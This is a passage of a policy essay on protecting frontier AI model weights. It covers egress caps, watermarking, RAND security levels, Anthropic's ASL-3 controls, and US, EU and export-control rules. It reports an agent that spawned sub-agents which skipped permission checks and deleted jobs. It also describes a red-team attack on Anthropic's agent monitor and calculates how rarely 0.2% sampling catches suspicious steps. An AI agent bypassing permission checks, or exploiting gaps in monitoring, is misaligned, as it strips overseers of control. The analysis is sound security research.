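which is one and a half times the size of the 2-terabyte file. No cap on the total could both serve these customers and keep the weights in. The defenders have to inspect the traffic instead, and look for weights that an intruder has disguised as ordinary answers.

Brown and colleagues estimated how fast such a disguised theft could go. They assumed a model with 1.8 trillion parameters and an attacker who controls 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the data those accounts receive. With text alone, the theft would take

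28.8 trillion bits / 4.8 billion bits per day = 6,000 days,

or about 190 days with 32-fold compression. If each user also received one image a day, the times would fall to about 118 days and less than 4 days. Half an hour of speech per user would bring even the uncompressed theft down to 6 days. A developer that adds pictures and voice to its product may therefore weaken its protection against theft without changing anything in its security. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the servers that hold the language model apart from those that produce images and speech, so that only text has to leave the first group.

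This helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about output limits. A strict cap can cause little disruption for an internal research model, but the same cap would shut down a popular chatbot.

Under the draft standard, the public cannot reach anything on the SL5 network, so a company could not sell access to a model and keep all copies of it at SL5. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed it as an open problem whether anyone could keep running models at SL5 at all. RAND made an exception for models in commercial use and called for new hardware that would let customers use a model without exposing its weights.

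An unreleased model, and a base model in particular, is easier to seal off because it has no customers. But "internal" does not always mean that little data leaves the enclave. One copy on 16 chips, at the 2,000 tokens per second assumed earlier, would already produce more than twice what a 32-kilobit cap allows. A thousand copies doing automated research would produce

1,000 × 2,000 × 36 = 72 million bits per second,

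and only one token in 2,250 could leave. Most of those tokens would be reasoning that nobody outside needs. Thiergart and colleagues propose deleting the reasoning and combining results before anything leaves. The strong model could also send out only a short plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside the enclave would then carry out. Whether research would still go fast enough under these conditions is something a laboratory could find out fairly cheaply, by imposing the cap on one team before building any enclave.

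### Marking the weights

A developer can also change the weights themselves to make them harder to steal or to recognise them later. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of doing this.

Researchers trained a model so that its weights would be harder to compress, but this raised the thief's costs by only 3% to 10%. They also examined a scheme that keeps altering the weights without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. An attacker could easily undo the alterations for a single layer, but recovering a whole model proved much harder.

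Watermarks did better. The researchers hid a 128-bit message in one layer of a model by making tiny changes to some of its weights. The message can record when and where the developer made that copy of the model, for example on which server. Adding the message took a tenth of a second, and it was still fully readable after the researchers fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens.

If a stolen model turns up in public, a watermark could prove whose it is and show which copy got out. This would help the developer find and fix the weak point, and perhaps identify an insider. But a watermark can't recall the copy or stop anyone from using it. The developer also needs the stolen weights to read the watermark, and won't get them if a spy agency keeps them on its own machines.

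It is also unclear how well a watermark would hold up against a capable thief. Brown and colleagues didn't test attempts to remove it. Their fine-tuning run was about 800 times smaller than the billion-token run they used to repair a compressed model. Aggressive compression might itself wipe out small changes to the weights. Watermarks still require few enough resources to be worth using, mainly against leaks and careless thieves.

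### Research ideas

Even perfect protection for the weights would leave a rival another way to catch up. A state can steal the methods behind a model and build its own. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* deals with these methods, which range from new designs for neural networks to small tricks that make training more stable. RAND reports that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Two years of progress at this rate are worth

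2^(24/8) = 8 times

as much computing power, slightly more than the sevenfold lead that the United States has over China in AI chips. This overstates what a thief would gain, since Chinese laboratories make discoveries of their own and read the same published papers. It does suggest that stolen methods could make up for a good part of a shortage of chips, which stolen weights can do only for a single model.

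Someone with stolen weights can run the model at once, but using a stolen training method takes engineers, data and chips. The method can, however, improve every later model as well. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique for making models more helpful. A rival who had learned of it before publication could have used it to improve all of its future models.

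Research ideas are too scattered to keep in an enclave, and an egress limit of 32 kilobits per second would let a page of notes through in less than a second. The 20 experts who advised RAND worried most about people, including employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference or a party. A newer problem is that an AI coding assistant with access to all of a company's code might reveal one team's work to another.

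RAND's main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that no single person has all of it. It sets out five security levels for protecting insights. At level 2, staff share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. Level 3 adds formal groups with membership lists, and level 4 uses encryption to keep the groups' files separate. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive groups, staff may not work remotely on the protected ideas, and some staff might have to live on site.

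These restrictions hamper a laboratory more than weight enclaves do, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. The experts mostly agreed that strong protection was necessary against states and very burdensome, but disagreed about whether a given company's ideas warranted it. RAND accepts that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2. A state with plenty of chips and engineers could then target the researchers instead of the weights.

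## How well are the leading developers' weights protected now?

Anthropic says in its August 2026 Risk Report, as summarised by ai.rud.is, that its protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or states that attack using new combinations of unknown software flaws. It adds that no frontier developer can currently stop these attackers.

Anthropic can speak with authority only about its own defences, because it can't inspect those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the Chinese laboratories. Its own shortfall also looks better if every developer shares it. But Nevo has separately reached much the same view about existing facilities. A developer that disagreed would have to explain how it had solved problems that the SL5 Task Force still considers open, such as the lack of suitable chips.

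### What ASL-3 covers

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of stronger safeguards, including protection for the weights, that Anthropic applies to models that could seriously help someone cause a catastrophe. It comes from the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework revised many times since 2023. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic first used these safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, before it had decided whether the model needed them.

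The standard promised strong protection against "most attackers". The table sets Anthropic's list of attackers beside the RAND level that roughly corresponds to each.

| Attacker | Does ASL-3 cover it? | RAND level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal groups, corporate spies | Yes | SL3 |
| States using broad methods not aimed at Anthropic | Yes | No exact match |
| Employees without access to systems that process weights | Yes | SL3 |
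| Employees who have such access or can request it | No | SL3 |
| About ten non-state groups with the resources of a state | No | SL4, roughly |
| States that single out Anthropic | No | SL4 or SL5 |

The name of the fourth group, "sophisticated insiders", is misleading because Anthropic defines the group by access rather than skill. A researcher with no espionage skills belongs to it if he can request temporary access to a machine that handles weights. These are the employees a spy agency would most like to recruit. RAND expects a laboratory at SL3 to deal with insiders, so Anthropic's stated aim falls somewhat short of SL3 even if every ASL-3 measure works as intended.

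Anthropic has also changed its reason for excluding states from the attackers it aims to stop. In 2025 it excluded them because it expected tests to confirm that the model wouldn't make them much more dangerous. That is a fair argument about a model that mainly helps amateurs. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic instead said that stopping such attackers would take more investment in security than it had managed so far. Given Anthropic's June warning about Mythos 5, the first reason no longer holds for a model that strong, so only the second remains.

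### The ten controls

The February report lists ten controls on the weights. Four of them make a stolen password less useful. Staff can log in only from devices that Anthropic has approved, and they use a physical key that works only on the genuine site. Those with broad cloud permissions have to log in again every hour. Sensitive systems also reject commands from outside approved networks, even if the credentials are valid.

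A fifth control requires a second employee to approve access to the weights. Anthropic said in 2025 that the person asking must also give a reason, and that the permission expires automatically.

Other controls limit what an intruder can do after getting in. Employees' devices run only software Anthropic has approved in advance, and barriers between networks keep an intruder in a less sensitive system from reaching a more sensitive one. Cloud settings stop anyone from saving weights to storage outside the protected area. A central system collects logs and looks for unusual activity. Finally, an egress limit caps outgoing data, as described in the previous section.

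Most of these measures address the most common kind of break-in, in which an outsider takes over an employee's account or laptop. They protect less well against a state that plants an employee or tampers with equipment before delivery, though two-person approval makes theft harder for a lone insider.

The egress limit is hard to judge because the February report does not give the rate. At 1 megabit per second, a 2-terabyte file takes 185 days to send. At 1 gigabit per second it takes

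16,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 16,000 seconds,

or about four and a half hours. In 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and hoped to lower them over time until a thief could hardly get the weights out unnoticed. One early benefit was that setting any limit at all forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems. Anthropic also said that it might eventually have to move weights to a network with no outside connection, and it saw the limits as preparation for that.

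### What changed during 2026

The largest reported improvement came between the two risk reports. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in early April the security team started a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

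Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data. Its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, so staff have to permit each connection. Internal services now check each other's identity before they communicate. These changes address weaknesses, and few companies would take so many engineers off their products to make them. But Anthropic does not say how many accounts had standing access before or after the cut, and the risk from insiders depends a good deal on those numbers.

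By August the scope of ASL-3 hadn't changed, and the report listed the same ten controls. ai.rud.is points out that Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of them without saying which six. In February only the entry on two-person approval carried a note about redacted text. A company has good reason to hide its weak points from thieves, but the redactions also keep readers from knowing whether a control such as "network segmentation" covers every important network or has a large exception.

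Anthropic expects protecting its weights to get harder, for three reasons. It keeps adding computing power from different providers, some with less mature security than others. It thinks attackers will gain from better models faster than defenders will. It also expects stealing weights to become more attractive as stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make it harder to get a model's abilities without its safeguards by other means.

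Anthropic's advice to the industry is stricter than its own practice. The current version of its policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July (Anthropic, 2026). In it, Mowshowitz reports, Anthropic recommends that developers keep weight theft from significantly raising the risk of catastrophe, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access. Anthropic also plans ambitious research on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, to finish by the time its models can greatly speed up AI research. Mowshowitz saw only marginal progress on this research and the company's other preparations for that point.

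In late November, Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei might extend the delay if safety and security progress was still unsatisfactory in January. A delay gives the company time to improve the safeguards around a public product, but it does less to prevent theft, because a finished model's weights are on the company's computers whether or not customers can use it. A thief who takes them during the delay gets a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

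### The dispute over cloud companies

Anthropic depends on other companies' computers. In February 2026, customers could use Claude Opus 4.6 directly or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this arrangement breaks the security commitment in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

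The policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams. That would include teams from cloud companies such as Google, which is also one of Anthropic's main competitors. If a senior executive at Google decided to take the weights, the executive's staff could get to the machines, where the weights have to be decrypted for the model to run. The critic considers it close to impossible to defend a computer against people with unlimited physical access to it, and thinks hundreds of people could have both the opportunity and a motive.

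None of the policy's exclusions clearly covers this case. The thieves would not be working for a state, and with physical access to the machine they would not need a new chain of unknown software flaws. The policy also excludes about ten exceptionally capable non-state groups, but the critic doubts that a list that included Amazon and Google could stop at ten.

In a brief reply for Anthropic, Jason Clinton said that the policy's 14 May 2025 update, which put sophisticated insiders out of scope, addressed the concern. From this and another comment from the company's side, the critic concluded that Anthropic counts cloud companies' employees as insiders and their executives as sophisticated insiders. The critic found that reading unnatural because "insider" normally means a company's own employee or perhaps a contractor.

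The critic has the better case on the wording. The policy defines the two kinds of insider in a footnote to the words "internal employees", which hardly describes someone at Amazon. Anthropic's reading does fit the definition, because an engineer who services the servers has access to systems that process weights. The company also requires its partners to have security controls equivalent to its own, including audit logs, access approval and protection against insiders. Those controls should stop a dishonest technician, but probably not an executive who can order his staff to ignore them.

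Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on how one reads that footnote and on what its partners do, which they have not shown the public. If Anthropic is right that it kept its promise, the promise covered less than most readers would have thought. Either way, a spy agency can look for recruits at the cloud companies as well as at Anthropic. If 300 people at the cloud companies could reach the weights, the 0.1% risk per person assumed earlier would mean a 26% chance of at least one thief.

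A similar dispute would be harder to settle today because critics have less to check Anthropic against. The company's earlier policies set out specific controls for each level, but by February 2026 it had dropped those lists as too rigid. The added flexibility helps a security team whose threats change every few months.

### What outsiders can verify

Anthropic's 2025 report lists several outside checks. The company holds general security certifications, such as ISO 27001, for which auditors examine how it manages security. It hires specialists to attack its systems and pays for reports of flaws. Outside auditors also reviewed the first design of the ASL-3 controls and made suggestions that Anthropic called important but did not describe in the report. Anthropic wrote that it still wanted to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so at that time some people or systems could get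 around them.

Certifications are useful evidence that a company follows ordinary security practices properly, but weak evidence that it could stop a state with years to prepare and software flaws to exploit that no one else knows about. The share of staff working on security is even weaker evidence. At Anthropic it was 5.2% in May 2025, near the bottom of the 5–10% range that the company's ASL-3 standard anticipated, but a small team with the authority to stop a project may achieve more than a large one without it.

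The best-documented outside reviews concern other risks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed the August report's section on misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and that the company could have vetoed publication. METR did not inspect the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR's conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review. Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, could have asked for an external review of the report but had not.

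In another, more in-depth METR exercise, a staff member spent three weeks early in 2026 attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic had fixed some of them by August. In a comparable test of the weights' security, an outside team would try to move a harmless file the size of the weights out of the protected systems and publish how far it got.

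Without such tests, any placement of a company on RAND's scale is a guess. Its position depends on details such as how many copies of the weights exist and how independent its layers of security are, and publishing them would help attackers. The comparison of ASL-3 with SL3 above therefore describes what Anthropic is trying to achieve, and a laboratory can miss that target because of one forgotten server.

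### Unreleased, base and reduced-refusal models

The August report disclosed that Anthropic has an internal model, Model 2, that appears to be stronger than Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company does not plan to release it. On one of Anthropic's general measures, Model 2 is only about a month of progress ahead of Mythos 5. The difference is larger on CoBench, which tests whether models can find the causes of problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved. Model 2 found 62.8% of the causes and Mythos 5 found 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

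A rival government trying to speed up its own AI research would have good reason to prefer Model 2 to anything on sale. Yet Model 2's weights have only ASL-3 protection, the level Anthropic first used for Claude Opus 4 more than a year earlier. Mowshowitz objects strongly and thinks the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad. His objection seems right because, although the controls may have improved, Anthropic still does not claim they would stop the thieves who would gain most.

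Anthropic was somewhat more careful about who could use Model 2. Before making the model widely available to staff, it held a short review, based mostly on evidence from earlier checkpoints, and tried the model in parts of the company with better controls. These steps addressed what the model might do, and limiting its use does not by itself make the weights harder to steal.

On paper, ASL-3 depends on what a model could do if anyone had full access to it, not on whether it is for sale. The ten controls also refer to weights in general. Base models and reduced-refusal versions should therefore get the same protection as the finished product, but none of the ten mentions them separately. The weak point is probably timing, because a base model exists before anyone has tested what it can do after post-training. A developer that waits for the results may leave it under weaker protection during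 the months when it is most valuable. Anthropic's decision to protect Opus 4 before finishing its assessment is a good precedent. A developer could go further and give every checkpoint the protection it expects the final model to need.

Some models trained to refuse less have to run outside the developer's own offices. Claude Gov, which Anthropic trains to refuse fewer national-security requests, runs in Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret work. Its users need a security clearance and must connect from accredited networks. In February the strongest version was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker model than Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not monitor how Claude Gov was used, so the government had to catch any misuse itself.

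Outside testers also use unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, but they don't need the weights to do this. Under rules Anthropic published in August 2026, a tester's isolated environment should by default connect only to the model's API, and the API keys should stay outside the environment. A tester who breaks these rules could misuse the model, as the contractors did with Mythos Preview, but still wouldn't have a copy of it.

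At Anthropic, an employee needs a colleague's approval to reach the weights, but far more people can use the models. They increasingly do so through AI agents, not all of which the company monitors. In one case that ai.rud.is describes, an employee outside the monitoring system gave an agent a loosely defined task on a highly sensitive group of computers. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks. Anthropic found out when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company thinks the agent made an honest mistake but has no record to confirm it. Newer controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

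Where Anthropic does monitor agents, it often checks only a sample of what they do. It examined 0.2% of one broad category of internal traffic. If an agent took 100 suspicious steps there and the system sampled each one independently, the chance that it would examine at least one would be

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

A thief who controlled such an agent would still have to get past the approval rule and the egress limit to take any weights, but would have a good chance of exploring the company's systems without anyone looking at what he did.

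OpenAI protected one model much more strictly, but only after the Hugging Face incident in July 2026. It deactivated the unreleased research model involved, encrypted it and restricted access to it. Because nobody is running the model, a thief would need the decryption key as well as the file. A laboratory can do this only with models it doesn't need to run, and Anthropic's own staff use Model 2.

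## Should governments require stronger security for weights?

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that deals with the security of model weights, but none of these laws expressly requires a developer to protect its weights against a foreign state.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, which has to exceed 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For comparison, the largest K2-Horizon model uses about 23 billion parameters per token and learned from 17 trillion tokens before post-training. By the rule of thumb used earlier, this took

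6 × 23 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

about a fortieth of the threshold.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. Because "unreleased" describes the weights, the clause most naturally covers any weights the developer has not published, including those of a base model or of a product that customers can use only through an API.

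SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, so each developer decides how well to protect its weights. It may redact details from what it publishes to protect its cybersecurity. It breaks the law if it misleads the public or fails to do what it promised, which gives it a reason to promise little. If employees who manage these risks reasonably believe that the developer is violating the law, they can tell the state's attorney general, and the developer may not punish them for it.

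The duty to report a theft is weaker still. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to a state office, but a theft of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that discovered a spy agency had copied its model and used it to read another government's email would not have to report the theft under this clause, because nobody was injured. A California Legislature analysis of the bill lists the changes that weakened it, including limiting the definition of some incidents to those that cause actual harm and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million. The maximum is now $1 million per violation, about the price of three of the eight-chip servers described earlier.

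New York's original RAISE Act was stricter than California's law. It gave developers 72 hours to report incidents that raised the risk of critical harm, including unauthorised access to model weights, according to JD Supra. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law.

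The amended version, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has almost the same clause on weights as SB 53 and the same condition about death or injury. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike SB 53, it lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so the office might be able to bring back the duty to report thefts without a new law.

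### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", in the wording reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. The European Commission's *Recital 115* adds that this protection should also cover the physical infrastructure, where appropriate, throughout the model's life.

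A voluntary code of practice explains what "adequate" means, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Under the code, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each developer names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outside groups of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. Such outside groups are very close to RAND's class OC3, so the code's minimum level of security corresponds roughly to SL3.

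Developers must also consider "other expected threat actors" in light of what their models can do. The code does not name states, and it leaves developers to make the first judgement about which actors to expect. A regulator could still argue that anyone who builds a model like Mythos 5 should expect states to try to steal it.

The code is stricter than the American laws in several ways. It lists specific security measures, such as a register of every stored copy of the weights, background checks and outside security reviews. A developer that skips one has to achieve the same aim by other means. Developers have to report a theft of weights within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. They also commit to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks, including theft, acceptable. A company that admits it can't stop a determined state would have to explain why it finds that risk acceptable.

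The rules may still not cover unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The code's security measures apply during development, so they should cover the base model of a future product. It is much less clear whether they cover a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company does not plan to sell.

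The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It can demand documents, gain access to models for testing and order corrections. The European Commission's *Article 101* also lets it fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, so a large developer could face a far larger fine from the Commission than from California.

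| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations (a presumption) |
| Duty on weights | Publish security practices and follow them | Publish security practices and follow them | Provide adequate protection; the code sets a minimum |
| Which thefts to report | Those that cause death or injury | Those that cause death or injury | Any exfiltration of weights |
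| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Names states as attackers to stop? | No | No | No |

### Export controls

The United States has also tried to control where weights may go. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, trace how export controls spread from chips to models. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time, again with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The rule gave 18 close allies preferential access, almost completely cut off countries under arms embargoes, and capped the computing power that all other countries could import. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025,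 before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it with a similar framework.

The Cipher Brief notes that the export rules would also have required companies to secure models they stored or trained abroad. Withdrawing the rules therefore removed a security requirement as well as a trade restriction.

The government still had its general export powers. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used them to send Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could receive its Mythos and Fable models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the trigger was a way around the models' safeguards that exposed their full hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign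 employees. International access to Fable returned on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

This was the first time the United States had used export controls to restrict access to a running model. The weights had not been transferred. Before then, the government had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of American software as an export.

Export controls limit what a company may send or sell, but they don't stop a spy agency from stealing weights without a licence. Stealing valuable files from an AI company was already a crime, as Linwei Ding's conviction shows. Cutting off legal access may even make theft more attractive, because it leaves fewer other ways to use the model. Export controls help against theft mainly when they keep copies out of poorly protected data centres, or when the government makes good security a condition of the licence.

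Woodward and Rogoyski compare these controls with the American attempt in the 1990s to restrict exports of strong encryption. That attempt failed because the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and by 2000 the government had largely abandoned the restrictions. The comparison fits open-weight models well but secret weights less well, because secret weights exist in a limited number of places that can be guarded.

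### Why companies may protect weights too little

Economists would call weight theft an externality because much of the harm falls on people who had no part in deciding how well to protect the weights. If a spy agency steals a model and keeps the copy secret, the developer still has its model and its customers, while the agency's victims are other companies and governments.

Suppose that the chance of a theft is 5% a year and that a new security measure would halve it. The measure costs $100 million a year. A theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. Each year, the measure is worth

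- 2.5% × $1 billion = $25 million to the developer;
- 2.5% × $10 billion = $250 million to society as a whole.

A company that considers only its own losses will refuse to pay, although the measure is worth two and a half times its cost. The figures are invented, but whenever outsiders bear most of the harm, security is worth more to society than to the company.

Competition also discourages developers from tightening security. A developer whose security rules slow its research by 10% loses 1.2 months of progress in a year, in an industry where a lead is often only a few months long. Each company might accept such rules if its rivals did too, but not alone. Customers are unlikely to reward the more careful company, because they can't tell which one it is. A legal standard with outside inspections addresses both problems.

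Companies sometimes act alone, as Anthropic did when it moved engineers from its products to security work in 2026. But Anthropic also recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry than it meets itself, roughly what one would expect of a company that wants better security and worries about falling behind competitors.

A national law would leave foreign competitors free to move faster, but the leading American laboratories' closest competitors are mostly other American laboratories. The European rules also cover American companies that offer their models in Europe.

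### From voluntary guidelines to state-run sites

Some proposals would let companies decide whether to adopt stronger security. In 2024 the British government's technology department, DSIT, consulted on a voluntary code of practice for AI security, which it wanted to turn into a global standard. The Cipher Brief proposes that American security agencies publish voluntary guidelines for internal models, much as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention does for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Under its proposal, the government would also give classified briefings on who is trying to steal what, designate AI as critical infrastructure, put one agency in charge of supporting it, and encourage the industry to set up a centre for sharing warnings.

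The briefings seem clearly worthwhile because they cost little and much of the information in them is available only from governments. But neither briefings nor guidelines change what a company stands to gain or lose from expensive security.

Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what to do first. The respondents gave the highest score for importance to a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. Deterrence is difficult because a government can punish only a theft that it has noticed and traced. The list of priorities also includes methods for auditing AI companies and joint public and private investment in security measures that companies can't justify commercially. Public money would fix the problem in the example above without forcing anyone to act, but taxpayers would pay for it. None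 of the ten highest-ranked priorities is a legal requirement to reach a particular level of security.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants binding rules. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that federal agencies should be able to set formal standards, based on industry best practices, and hold companies to them. Companies would then no longer write their own rules.

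More demanding proposals involve the government directly in guarding the models. Gekker and colleagues propose a vetting system for people with access to sensitive AI. It would give companies some of the information that private background checks can't, and might be faster than an ordinary security clearance. A government could also keep the most dangerous models in its own facilities. Parts of this already exist, since Claude Gov runs in Amazon's clouds for classified work. State facilities would have guards and counterintelligence services that no company can match, but the government would also control who uses the models.

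### Cost and slower research

Nevo estimated that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and RAND expected SL4 to reduce productivity significantly. Slower research could also harm national security, because one reason to protect the weights is to stay ahead of a rival.

Suppose that the chance of a theft is 20% a year and that a theft would wipe out a lead of seven months. The expected loss is

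0.2 × 7 = 1.4 months a year.

If stricter security halves the risk, it saves 0.7 months. A 10% slowdown in research would lose 1.2 months and outweigh that saving, while a 5% slowdown would lose 0.6 months and roughly cancel it. The case for strict security therefore depends heavily on how much it slows researchers, and nobody has published a good measurement of that.

The calculation includes only the lead. A stolen model could also help a state break into networks or develop weapons, and preventing this may justify a slowdown that protecting the lead alone does not. A law can limit the burden by applying only where theft would matter. The European code exempts any model weaker than one the public can already download, and lets developers add protection in stages as their models improve. Its chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it.

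A law that required SL5 immediately would amount to a ban on holding the strongest models, because nobody knows how to reach that level yet. A more workable law would require companies to report every theft of weights and have outsiders check that they meet SL3, and it would set dates for the higher levels. The reporting duty is the easiest part to defend because it requires almost no work unless a theft happens, and other developers could use the warning.

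### Foreign-born researchers

Thiergart, objecting to clearances, pointed out that many technical employees of American laboratories are not US citizens. A rule that admits only citizens would exclude some of the best researchers, and some of those excluded might take their knowledge to a competitor abroad. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has already fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite.

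The June letter shows how easily a rule can shut such people out, since for two weeks it covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees.

A security law can apply access limits and two-person rules to everyone, regardless of nationality, and most researchers could keep working with the model under ordinary vetting. The objection is much stronger against requiring full clearances for everyone in a laboratory or strict secrecy about research ideas, because both would affect the whole staff.

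### Outside scrutiny and concentrated power

Stronger security can also keep out researchers who should have access to a model. They may need to examine its internal calculations or test a version without refusal training, and a company that wants to avoid embarrassment could refuse them on security grounds. California's SB 53 already exempts incident reports from public records requests and lets companies redact the documents they publish, though they must describe and justify what they remove and keep the full version for five years.

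The European code shows that a law can require both security and outside scrutiny. Developers must normally let qualified outsiders test their models and, where appropriate, give them access to the least restricted version. The code treats 20 business days as enough for most tests. Developers usually may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The evaluators need their own information security procedures, and most can work through an interface without holding a copy of the weights.

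The worry that strict security concentrates power is harder to answer. Strict security is expensive, so it favours the largest companies. It also means that only a few executives and officials know what the strongest models can do. Officials who inspect security could gradually come to decide who may use a model. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the June letter came without published criteria, and other leading developers have reportedly accepted government approval of the customers for their most advanced systems.

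Weak security doesn't spread power fairly either, since it helps whoever steals the model. But strong security does nothing to control the model's owner. A security law therefore needs limits of its own, such as public criteria, a right of appeal to the courts and regular reports to legislators. It should also separate decisions about preventing theft from decisions about who may buy access. SB 53 has one useful provision of this kind, which requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks they have assessed from their own internal use of their models. A government that kept the models in its own facilities would need even stronger checks, because it would be both inspector and owner.

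### Open-weight models

Defenders of open-weight models worry that a duty to guard weights will grow into a ban on publishing them. However, the withdrawn American export rule covered only closed models, and the European security commitments end once a developer makes the weights public. A small company or university laboratory is also unlikely to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations soon. The lower European threshold is a bigger concern. The code's chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed it within a few years, and they urged the Commission to update it.

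Still, the worry has a logical basis. Requiring a developer to guard a dangerous model against spies is hard to reconcile with letting the same developer publish it. A government that requires strong security for such a model will eventually have to decide whether anyone may release it. That decision should depend on what the model adds to those already available, which is also the test for whether the European code requires security at all. Publishing most open-weight models would add little.

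### The risk of an arms race

If a government treats AI models as military secrets, its rivals may conclude that they are in a race. They could respond with more spying and larger programmes of their own, and secrecy would make it harder for either side to know how far ahead the other is. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite navigation systems because the United States controlled the Global Positioning System (GPS) and could deny it to others in a crisis.

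The GPS example is a better argument against cutting off access than against guarding weights. Other countries built alternatives to GPS because they feared losing a service they relied on, but a developer can guard its weights and still sell everyone access to the model.

Better security might even slow a race. A laboratory whose weights are easy to steal gains less from pausing to make a dangerous model safer, because a rival may already have a copy and use it without pausing. Two governments that agreed to hold back certain models would also need to prevent others from stealing them. But a country confident in its lead may move faster. Nobody can test these arguments in advance, so the risk of a race is a reason to be careful about military language and trade restrictions, but a weak reason to leave the weights poorly protected.

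### Countries without their own frontier developers

Most countries have no frontier AI developer, and their main complaint in 2026 was about losing access to models. In June, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to the two Anthropic models without warning. The French president said publicly that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

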